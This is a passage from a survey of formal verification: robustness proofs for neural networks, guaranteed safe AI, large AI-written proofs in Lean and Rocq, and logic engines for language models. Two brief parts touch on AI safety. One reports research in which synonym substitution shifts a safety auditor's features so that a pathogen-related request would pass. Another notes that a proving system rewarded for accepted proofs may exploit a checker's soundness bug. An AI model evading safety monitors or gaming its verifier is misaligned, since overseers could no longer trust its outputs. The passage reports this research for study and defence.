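| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not alter the label | 20 minutes on average |

The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

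The field has moved quickly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes work concentrated on the robustness of image classifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. A year later, the main track had 24 sets and 13 verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. A team at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

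The people who propose problems tailor them to what verifiers can handle, so the 94% figure does not mean that verifiers can settle 94% of the properties an engineer might care about. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers, and the designers of an object-detection problem replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Almost a third of the problems also concern the sentence classifiers, which are tiny.

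Without such selection, one team in the competition checked 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers trained to be robust, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and 14% for the worst network. That network labelled 85% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 60% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel. The difference comes from images on which the verifier ran out of time and images where a small change does alter the label.

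A result that a verifier reports as proved is also less certain than a theorem that Lean has accepted. Verifiers are large programs with bugs. For NeuralSAT, which came fourth, the organizers counted 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and for the winner they counted one. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so an output very close to a boundary may fall on either side. In the long term, the organizers aim to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

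### Larger networks and language models

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network in the competition's main track, but it is still tiny compared with a current language model. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, which needs about 4 gigabytes for its parameters before the verifier starts calculating bounds.

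They tried two ways of splitting the work across two GPUs. The first halved peak memory but forced the verifier to fall back on interval bounds in places, and on a six-layer network the results differed from the single-GPU bounds by more than 700. Bounds that loose are sound but useless in practice. The second method gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU but cut peak memory by only 34–39%. Neither method saves nearly enough memory to scale from the networks in the competition to a large language model.

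For language models, researchers must also decide what region to verify, because a word cannot be changed by 1/255. They work with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token (a word or piece of a word). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes to these numbers could alter the next token predicted by the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For 45 of 50 texts, the method certified that the predicted token would stay ahead of its 19 closest alternatives. Against the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it certified this for only 20 of the texts.

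This result has two limitations. The largest change allowed was about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no text except the original. The result is also not a proof, because part of the calculation uses an error estimate from sampling. Zhang and colleagues double this estimate as a precaution, and they found no counterexamples when they searched 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model.

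Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that contain real changes of wording. They state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they examined one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2 but also in larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B. They studied a kind of auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate part of a language model, using internal features that people can label. An auditor might refuse a request because the active features concern dangerous pathogens. In one example, substituting synonyms changed the active features from the "pathogen" sense of "culture" to the "workplace" sense, so the auditor would have let the request through.

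Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed maximum for how much the imitation could differ from the original anywhere in a region around a sentence. This maximum was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and larger in later layers. Retraining one imitation network with verification in mind reduced its maximum by about 90%.

To verify a whole model, they propose proving that each block's outputs stay inside the region that the next block's proof assumes. The regions they can handle are too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. Proofs over larger regions may also fail because the property is false there. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of their tests, though some of those changes may have been reasonable.

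Another option is to stop trying to cover every input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a bound could be useful for a service that answers ordinary users. It is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs, because someone who finds a one-in-a-billion prompt can send it repeatedly.

### Why "do no harm" is hard to verify

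The ACAS Xu properties concern only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas "do not hit a pedestrian" concerns what happens in a street. To express that requirement as a region X and a set S, engineers would need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has done. They would also need to know how the car responds to each steering or braking command, because each response changes the next image.

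Researchers have a partial remedy for the first difficulty. In one VNN-COMP problem, one network estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead from a small camera image, and another generates such images from a stated distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The verifier treats the two as a single network. It can then prove that, for a small range of distances and scenes, the estimate stays close to the stated distance. Nobody has to define a vehicle in pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include those from a real camera with mud on its lens.

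Harm is even harder to define, and a set of acceptable sentences cannot capture it, because the same sentence can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another. A recommended dose of medicine, for example, may be safe for an adult but dangerous for a child.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) study *guardrail classifiers*, models that screen requests to a language model. They argue that harmful behaviour has no natural specification over text, so they defined one over the values in a classifier's last internal layer. They ran 10,000 toxic statements through the classifier, recorded each statement's values as a point, and drew boxes around the points. The specification is that the classifier flags every point inside a box.

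Only the classifier's final step remains to be verified, which is easy. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the first number in a box ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, with weights of 2 and −1. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, at one corner of the box. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier does not flag that corner, so it is a counterexample.

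Kezins and colleagues found such counterexamples in every configuration of boxes they tried, for classifiers they had built from three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. But these counterexamples are points in the last layer, which they cannot turn back into text, and there may be no text that produces them. Even a successful proof would not have shown that the classifier catches all toxic statements, because it would establish exact facts about a region whose connection to harm is only statistical. For the largest model, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic statements they had held back for testing.

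### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to deal with the outside world by including a description of it in the proof. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system and its surroundings affect each other.
- A **safety specification** states which outcomes in that model are acceptable.
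- A **verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A self-driving car in a car park shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the world model assumes the following:

- The car never exceeds 2 metres per second.
- It starts braking within half a second of a pedestrian coming into range, then loses 4 metres per second of speed each second.
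- Pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second.
- The sensors detect everyone in range.

The specification is that the car is never moving when it touches a pedestrian. A simple safety rule is to brake whenever anyone is within 3.5 metres and stay stopped until nobody is.

The proof takes a few lines. The car travels at most 1 metre before it starts braking and 0.5 metres while braking, and it stops within one second. A pedestrian covers at most 2 metres in that second. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 3.5 metres before the car stops. The proof holds for any software that steers the car, including a neural network of any size, provided that the braking rule always overrides it.

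The proof's weak points are all in its assumptions about pedestrian speed and braking. A child running at 5 metres per second needs a gap of 6.5 metres. On ice the car might slow by only 1 metre per second each second. It would then take 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop, and even a slow pedestrian would need a gap of 8 metres. The theorem remains true in both situations, but its assumptions no longer match the real car park.

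Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling the relevant effects cautiously where possible. The engineers could assume that pedestrians run at 10 metres per second, which raises the braking distance to 11.5 metres. This covers the running child, but in a busy car park the car would hardly ever move. A more accurate model would allow a smaller margin, so the quality of the model determines whether the guarantee is both true and useful.

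The assumption about sensors is probably the hardest to justify. If a neural network detects the pedestrians, the proof depends on a claim about perception that nobody can fully specify. Testing can show that the detector is usually right, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions. A model might be right 99.99% of the time and still make most of its errors in near-collisions, which are rare in its training data.

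The proposal allows for some uncertainty by letting a guarantee use a probability distribution over several world models. If the braking rule works in models with a combined probability of 99.9%, the chance of a violation is at most 0.1%. But someone has to choose those probabilities, and the bound doesn't account for events that appear in none of the models. Alglave and Cousot's guard for AI agents has a similar limit, because it is sound only relative to a set of possible worlds that each application's developers have to supply.

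These problems grow with the scope of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. This is a good reply for a car park, where speeds, distances and braking cover most of what matters, but a poor one for a general assistant that must not cause serious harm. The assistant's world model would have to include what people do with its answers, and nobody has an accurate mathematical theory of human behaviour.

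A narrower specification, such as one that forbids an assistant from sending files outside the company, is more practical, but meeting it guarantees much less than safety in general.

Later work has mostly advanced the approach in limited settings. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops *shields*, which use a formal model to stop a controller from taking unsafe actions, and tests them on simulated cars, including cars whose observations arrive late. For a car-park scenario, it combines separate models of the car and the pedestrian and calculates a shield from them. The drone problem in VNN-COMP uses a learned world model, a small network trained to approximate how a drone moves, so the resulting proof of stability applies to that approximation and not directly to a physical drone.

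*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a research programme in which agents would learn models of their surroundings that people can analyse formally. As an agent explored, it would improve its predictions and also build a simpler symbolic model for the verifier. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error in such simplified models. A reliable bound on that error would answer part of the objection about inaccurate models.

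AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, so the verifier is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. This helps much less with the world model or the specification, where the difficulty is finding out whether a formal description matches reality.

### Three versions of the access model

The company that replaced its `may_read` rule with a trained model can now get a better answer, depending on how it built the model.

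Suppose the model is a small network with 40 numbers as inputs, one of which is 1 if the person belongs to a team that owns the document and 0 if not. "No outsider gets access" then becomes an exact property, that the network refuses whenever that input is 0, whatever the other 39 inputs are. Verifiers routinely handle networks of this size, so the auditor would probably get either a proof or a specific request that the network would wrongly grant. Claims of proof are best supported for narrow properties like this one, about small networks with meaningful inputs. The company would still have to make sure the membership records are right.

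Now suppose the company uses a large language model that reads each request and the employee's emails. No current verifier can prove this property of the model itself. But the company can use the old rule as a guard, like the one on the passport agent, and prove that the surrounding software never releases a document unless the rule allows it. For large models, the most useful proofs available are about the components around them.

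Their drawback is that the old rule still blocks an employee who has changed teams but has work to hand over, unless someone writes in an exception.

Finally, the company might want a guarantee that, under the whole arrangement, no outsider ever learns what is in the ledger. Anyone on the audit team could read it aloud over the telephone, so a proof would have to assume that nobody does.

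## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it now costs

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The program may still fail to do something its users wanted if the specification leaves it out. This difference between the specification and what people wanted is called the *specification gap*. For decades a bigger obstacle was the cost of proof, which made verification too expensive for most software. AI systems cut that cost sharply during 2026, so the specification gap now matters more.

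### A specification for sorting

Valmari and Halttunen's sorting example shows how easily a specification can leave a gap. If it requires only that the output be ordered and have the same values as the input, a program can turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 and still satisfy it. Requiring each value to occur equally often in the input and output closes the gap, as does matching their positions one to one.

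Let I be the input and A the output, with positions numbered from 0 to n − 1, and let count(v, L) be the number of times the value v occurs in the list L. Two conditions are then enough:

$$A[i-1] \le A[i] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1,$$

$$\mathrm{count}(v, A) = \mathrm{count}(v, I) \quad \text{for every value } v.$$

For the input 1, 1, 2, the second condition requires the output to contain two 1s and one 2, and the first requires them to be in order. Any list of numbers has exactly one output that meets both conditions. In Dafny, the second condition takes one line, `ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))`. A multiset is a collection that counts repeated elements separately.

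Sorting records is harder to specify. Suppose someone sorts an alphabetical staff list by team. They probably want the names within each team to stay alphabetical, but the two conditions, applied to the team column, do not require this. A sort that keeps tied records in their original order is *stable*. Valmari and Halttunen point out that stability is fairly easy to understand but quite complicated to formalize. The specification of one verified program needed an extra array to record each element's original position.

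They also doubt that a formal proof is always the most convincing argument. Many sorting programs change a list only by swapping two elements, and anyone can see that a swap neither adds nor loses anything. *Counting sort* instead tallies how many elements have each value and uses the tallies to calculate where each element goes. It is not obvious from the code that the output has the same elements as the input, so a machine-checked proof adds more confidence.

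### The cost of proof before AI

Valmari and Halttunen describe a machine-checked proof for a Java version of counting sort. It has 372,307 steps, and people had to guide the theorem prover through 2,228 of them. They also supplied the loop invariants and rewrote a few lines of code in ways that look trivial to a programmer but helped the prover a lot. About a fifth of the detailed guidance concerned the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input, which was awkward both to specify and to prove.

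Verifying a highly optimized sorting program of more than 900 lines took about four person-months and some 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the tools. The team found and fixed a bug that could make the program run forever.

The best-known verified whole system is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

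Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics, because a proof checker makes a language model's mistakes harmless. Kleppmann also expected AI to increase demand for verification, because people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves.

### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

This prediction got its largest test so far in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

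The team avoided writing most of the specifications from scratch by starting from existing *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test includes a small program, called the entry point, that passes an input to a library. A tool called a fuzzer runs this program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software. The team turned these tests into proofs that the program cannot crash on any input, up to a limit on size, rather than just the inputs tried.

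EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error (using memory the program should not touch). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

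A made-up image library shows how a machine-checked proof can uncover a bug. Each image file starts with a byte n that gives the length of the picture's title, and the library copies the title into a 100-byte buffer.

1. The fuzzer happens to try only titles shorter than 100 bytes, and the library handles them all.
2. To prove that the library is safe, Claude has to show that each instruction that writes to memory stays within the allotted space. For the copying loop, this means that the position i is always less than 100.
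3. The loop guarantees only that i is less than n, and n can be as large as 255. The property is therefore false, and a file with n = 200 would overwrite 100 bytes of other data.
4. Claude changes the library to reject titles longer than 100 bytes. Now i < n and n ≤ 100, so i < 100, and the proof goes through.
5. Rocq's kernel checks the finished proof.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times the length of seL4's proof, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq's kernel checks them.

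Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs, some of them years old, in code that developers had already fuzzed. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow like the one in the example above. These bugs are good evidence that the proofs add something to testing.

The proofs concern compiled machine code, so they work for existing software and do not depend on the compiler being free of bugs. But the team compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, while most laptops and servers use x86. The proofs do not cover the same libraries compiled for x86, because the instructions are different. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what Leip's company believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model, and that the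 project combined AI models with expert guidance.

The guarantee has several other limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, and a library may have functions that none of them call.
- Each program runs on a single thread, so the proofs say nothing about errors that arise when several threads share data.
- Each program contains all its library code in one file, whereas many real programs load libraries as they start.
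- The proofs assume a fixed amount of memory, a model of how Linux behaves, and hardware that works properly.

Anthropic and Theorem also failed to prove some of their targets, so the 123 libraries are only the successes. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved targets and the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

The largest limit of a proof is that it guarantees only the specified property. An image library that turned every picture into a blank square would meet a specification that only required it never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for; for example, an access program that wrongly lets Ben read the ledger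 still exits normally.

The comparison with seL4 is therefore uneven. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel always meets its specification, a much stronger guarantee than that it never crashes.

### Proofs that software does its job

Other work from 2026 proves stronger properties. Within the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard for that format. In a separate project that de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes, a general-purpose AI translated the zlib library from C into Lean and then proved that

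$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for any data d smaller than about a billion bytes and any compression level ℓ. Users of a compression program certainly want this. But a pair of programs that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it as well. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, and those tests are the evidence that it reads and writes the real format. Here the tests cover part of what the theorem leaves out.

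Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Because that description could be wrong, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases. Amazon's engineers tested the specification of their authorization engine in much the same way, by comparing the new engine with the old one.

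In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. In Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, the division of labour is clear. One AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The proofs cover compiled code and include these properties:

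- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals a user's current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.
- **Authentication.** A user is talking to the person they think they are talking to.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works, which people have to trust. A reviewer can therefore ignore all but about one line in 250, but those 26,000 lines are still three times as long as all of seL4's C code.

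Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a *Wired* report that the project took four weeks and found no new flaws. The researchers also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is a good test of a specification, because one that was too weak might have let the faulty versions pass, but it shows only that the specification rules out flaws like those.

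EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging and leave out much of Signal's library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists further omissions, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through things like how long a calculation takes). The theorems would still be true if a phone generated predictable keys, even though an attacker could guess those keys and read the messages.

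A smaller project shows more clearly how much labour AI saves. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, while Sergey had to supply the new ideas, such as how to reason about function calls, which took two days. The project took 27 working days, using models from several generations ago. If the estimate that one person would have needed five or six months without AI is right, the work went four or five times faster.

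| Project | What the proof covers | Time | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The code does what its specification says | 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| CompCert compiler | Compiled programs behave like their source code | About 3 person-years | 42,000 |
| Move borrow checker | The checker's rules are correct | 27 working days | 39,000 |
| 123 libraries | Programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | A few weeks | 180 million |
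| Signal, one-to-one messaging | Selected security properties | Four weeks | 6.5 million |

The first two times measure labour, while the last two measure how long a team took and leave out the cost of running the models. Anthropic's page names 15 authors, so if all of them had worked full-time for a month, the labour would be 15 person-months, which is still very little for 123 libraries.

### Benchmarks on verification conditions

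Benchmarks show that AI systems improved quickly at the routine part of this work. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) collects 600 verification conditions, the formulas that program verifiers have to prove. Half come from well-known algorithms and puzzles, and half from real C code, including parts of Linux.

People had already verified all these programs, so the original conditions were easy. Xu and colleagues made them harder by deleting the intermediate steps that programmers had written to help the tools. They then chose a mix of conditions, about 22% of which conventional provers could solve.

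The best language model tested solved 2.08% of the verification conditions on the first attempt, while Sledgehammer, a tool that passes problems to conventional provers, solved 18%. After eight attempts, the best model reached only 11.46%. Verification conditions are long formulas with many nested brackets, and more than 24% of the models' proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle contained syntax errors. At least 9% failed because the models had invented definitions or theorems.

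These 2025 models wrote whole proofs without seeing the checker's error messages. By October 2026, the agent system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* had settled 597 of a set of 600. The earlier result is therefore a poor guide to what AI can prove now.

Both tests leave out much of the work of verification, because someone must write a specification before there is a condition to prove. Xu and colleagues also kept the original loop invariants and deleted only the other hints. Near-perfect scores on such conditions mean that an AI system can almost always finish a proof once people or other AI systems have set it up.

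### What "checked in Lean" establishes

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is correct as stated. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has worked on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, explains how to interpret this guarantee in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

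$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\ \text{if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A correct version must require a, b and c to be positive.

In this example the missing condition makes the statement too strong, and anyone who tried to prove it would notice. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because they are easier to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate the incorrect claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim in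 this form.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is the proof itself. If one were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove.

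Buzzard asks the same question about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits the idea that checking prevents mistakes, but three papers are too few to show it, since three chosen at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

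A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

The second question is whether the code compiles, which someone has to test. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

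Lean code can also compile without a full proof, because users can write `sorry` in place of a missing step or add their own assumptions. Xu and colleagues therefore did not count proofs that contained such placeholders. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so both `sorry` and added assumptions are easy to find.

The kernel is also a program, and a *soundness bug* could make it accept a proof of something false. Lean had such a bug in 2026, and its developers fixed it and published an account of what had gone wrong. These bugs matter more when AI systems write the proofs, because a system rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to exploit a loophole that no person would have looked for. A fairly simple remedy is to check the proofs again. Lean proofs spell out every step, so both the repaired kernel and independently written checkers can do this, and a false theorem would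 have to pass them all.

Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's Lean code would fail these tests, but nobody had yet run all of them on many of the papers. The tests for compilation and hidden assumptions are largely mechanical, but comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning requires someone who understands both.

### Who writes the specifications

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less work to produce, the main difficulty moves to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but they give a good deal of evidence.

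In one benchmark, Claude had to describe part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, in a specification language called TLA+. Etcd uses a method called Raft to keep the copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with how etcd works.

In another case, an AI model described how servers in a system called ZooKeeper vote for a leader. When a server changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote, but the AI-written description kept both, so a proof based on it would have been about a different system. Across the leading models, descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

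Translating mathematics had similar problems. One agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. AI reviewers do not fully solve this. In a study of program specifications, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

However, the largest verification projects of 2026 needed people to write fairly little specification. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from fuzz tests that programmers had written for another purpose, and DeepMind used an agent with human guidance. Even an imperfect specification can be useful. Tolmach and Klaus mention an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real whether or not the formal model was accurate everywhere.

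AI systems can also help people find gaps. They can run a formal model and the real program on the same inputs and report any differences. They can check that a theorem's assumptions can be satisfied, which would have exposed the faulty translation of 3ˣ = 5. They can also look for bad outputs that a specification allows, such as 1, 2, 2 as a sorted version of 1, 1, 2, and show them to a programmer, who can reject that result without reading any logic. These methods and better AI models will probably lower the failure rates.

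The skill of writing formal notation may therefore not stay scarce for long. But people will still have to decide what a system should do, because the answer often isn't in the code. Suppose an AI system formalizes the company's access program and finds that deputies can read whatever the people they stand in for can read. This may be the company's policy or a programmer's mistake. The AI can point it out, explain its consequences and prove whichever rule the company prefers, but someone at the company has to choose the rule.

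## Do language models reason more reliably with a logic engine?

People usually ask language models questions in ordinary English. The model can work out the answer itself, or it can translate the question into logic and leave the inference to an engine such as Prolog, an SMT solver or a theorem prover. Researchers call this translation *autoformalization*. An engine cannot correct a bad translation, so using one helps when the model makes more mistakes in inference than in translation.

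### One puzzle from English to logic

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, trace a puzzle from ProofWriter, a set of artificial reasoning problems. It has 14 premises, and these are the ones that matter:

| Premise | Translation |
|---|---|
| Bob is cold and red. | `cold(bob)`, `red(bob)` |
| Anyone cold is smart. | if `cold(X)` then `smart(X)` |
| Smart people are furry. | if `smart(X)` then `furry(X)` |
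| Furry, red people are big. | if `furry(X)` and `red(X)` then `big(X)` |
| Big people are kind. | if `big(X)` then `kind(X)` |
| Anyone kind and big is not green. | if `kind(X)` and `big(X)` then not `green(X)` |

The question is whether "Bob is green" is true, false or uncertain. The language model Grok 4.3, reasoning in English, correctly inferred that Bob is smart. It made no further inferences, wrote that nothing connected Bob with being green or not green, and answered "uncertain".

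A theorem prover first tries to prove `green(bob)` and fails, because no rule concludes that anyone is green. It then tries to prove the opposite. It assumes that Bob is green and looks for a contradiction:

1. Bob is cold, so he is smart.
2. He is smart, so he is furry.
3. He is furry and red, so he is big.
4. He is big, so he is kind.
5. He is kind and big, so he is not green, which contradicts the assumption.

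The answer is therefore "false". The prover has to try both sides because ProofWriter's "uncertain" questions rule out Prolog's closed-world assumption.

Even this translation involves a choice. A model could translate "Smart people are furry" as "anyone who is a person and smart is furry", which is faithful to the English. But no premise states that Bob is a person, so the inference would fail at the second step and the prover, too, would return "uncertain".

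### Logic-LM in 2023

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach on three OpenAI models and five sets of logic questions. Each model either reasoned step by step in English or translated the question for a suitable engine. If a translation would not run, the system used the English reasoning instead.

With an engine, GPT-4's accuracy on logic questions from the US law school admission test rose from 35% to 43%. On puzzles about ordering objects, it rose from 75% to 88%. But on PrOntoQA, a set of simple artificial deductions, it fell from 99% to 83%. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy rose by about 8 points for ChatGPT, 9 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

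*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that do not run from those that run but describe the wrong problem. GPT-4 produced both. Only 33% of its translations of the law school questions ran, and only 60% of those gave the right answer. Pan and colleagues sent the engine's error messages back to GPT-4. Such messages can help with a missing bracket but not with a misunderstood sentence. After this feedback, 40% of the translations ran, but the share of those with the right answer did not improve.

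### Search and common sense

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) shows how much the effect of a logic engine depends on the task. Its tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. GPT-4o solved 28% of the puzzles alone, 59% with Prolog and 72% with a constraint solver in Python.

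These puzzles require a lot of trial and error, which suits a solver, but the language models mostly reasoned forward from the clues. On puzzles with four houses and four features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone solved 10%, while GPT-4o with the Python solver solved 75%.

Part of the gain came from the instructions, in which He and Wang gave GPT-4o a worked example of a puzzle translated sentence by sentence. Without the example, GPT-4o solved 29% of the puzzles with Prolog, hardly more than it solved alone, and 38% with Python.

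On EntailmentBank, which tests whether a conclusion follows from facts about everyday science, GPT-4o scored 82% alone and 27% with Prolog. He and Wang attribute the drop partly to rules that people leave unsaid. For example, someone who hears that a car is at a repair shop knows that it is not at home, but a logic engine can infer this only if the translation includes a rule that nothing is in two places at once.

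### Checking one step at a time

Canoğlu and Qara tested five more recent models, most of them small, in 2026. They compared English reasoning and whole-problem translation with a hybrid method:

1. The model writes a chain of steps in English, lists the premises that each step uses, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain".
2. A prover checks each step as a small problem of its own and discards any it cannot prove.
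3. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed. Otherwise the model's answer stands.

The average accuracy of the five models was as follows:

| Test set | English reasoning | Whole problem translated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO: 182 problems written by experts in natural English | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA: 210 problems that need six to nine steps | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
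| ProofWriter: 225 artificial problems with short premises | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |

Translating the whole problem into logic worked best on ProofWriter, where the sentences are simple, but it did worse than using no engine on FOLIO, where they are more natural.

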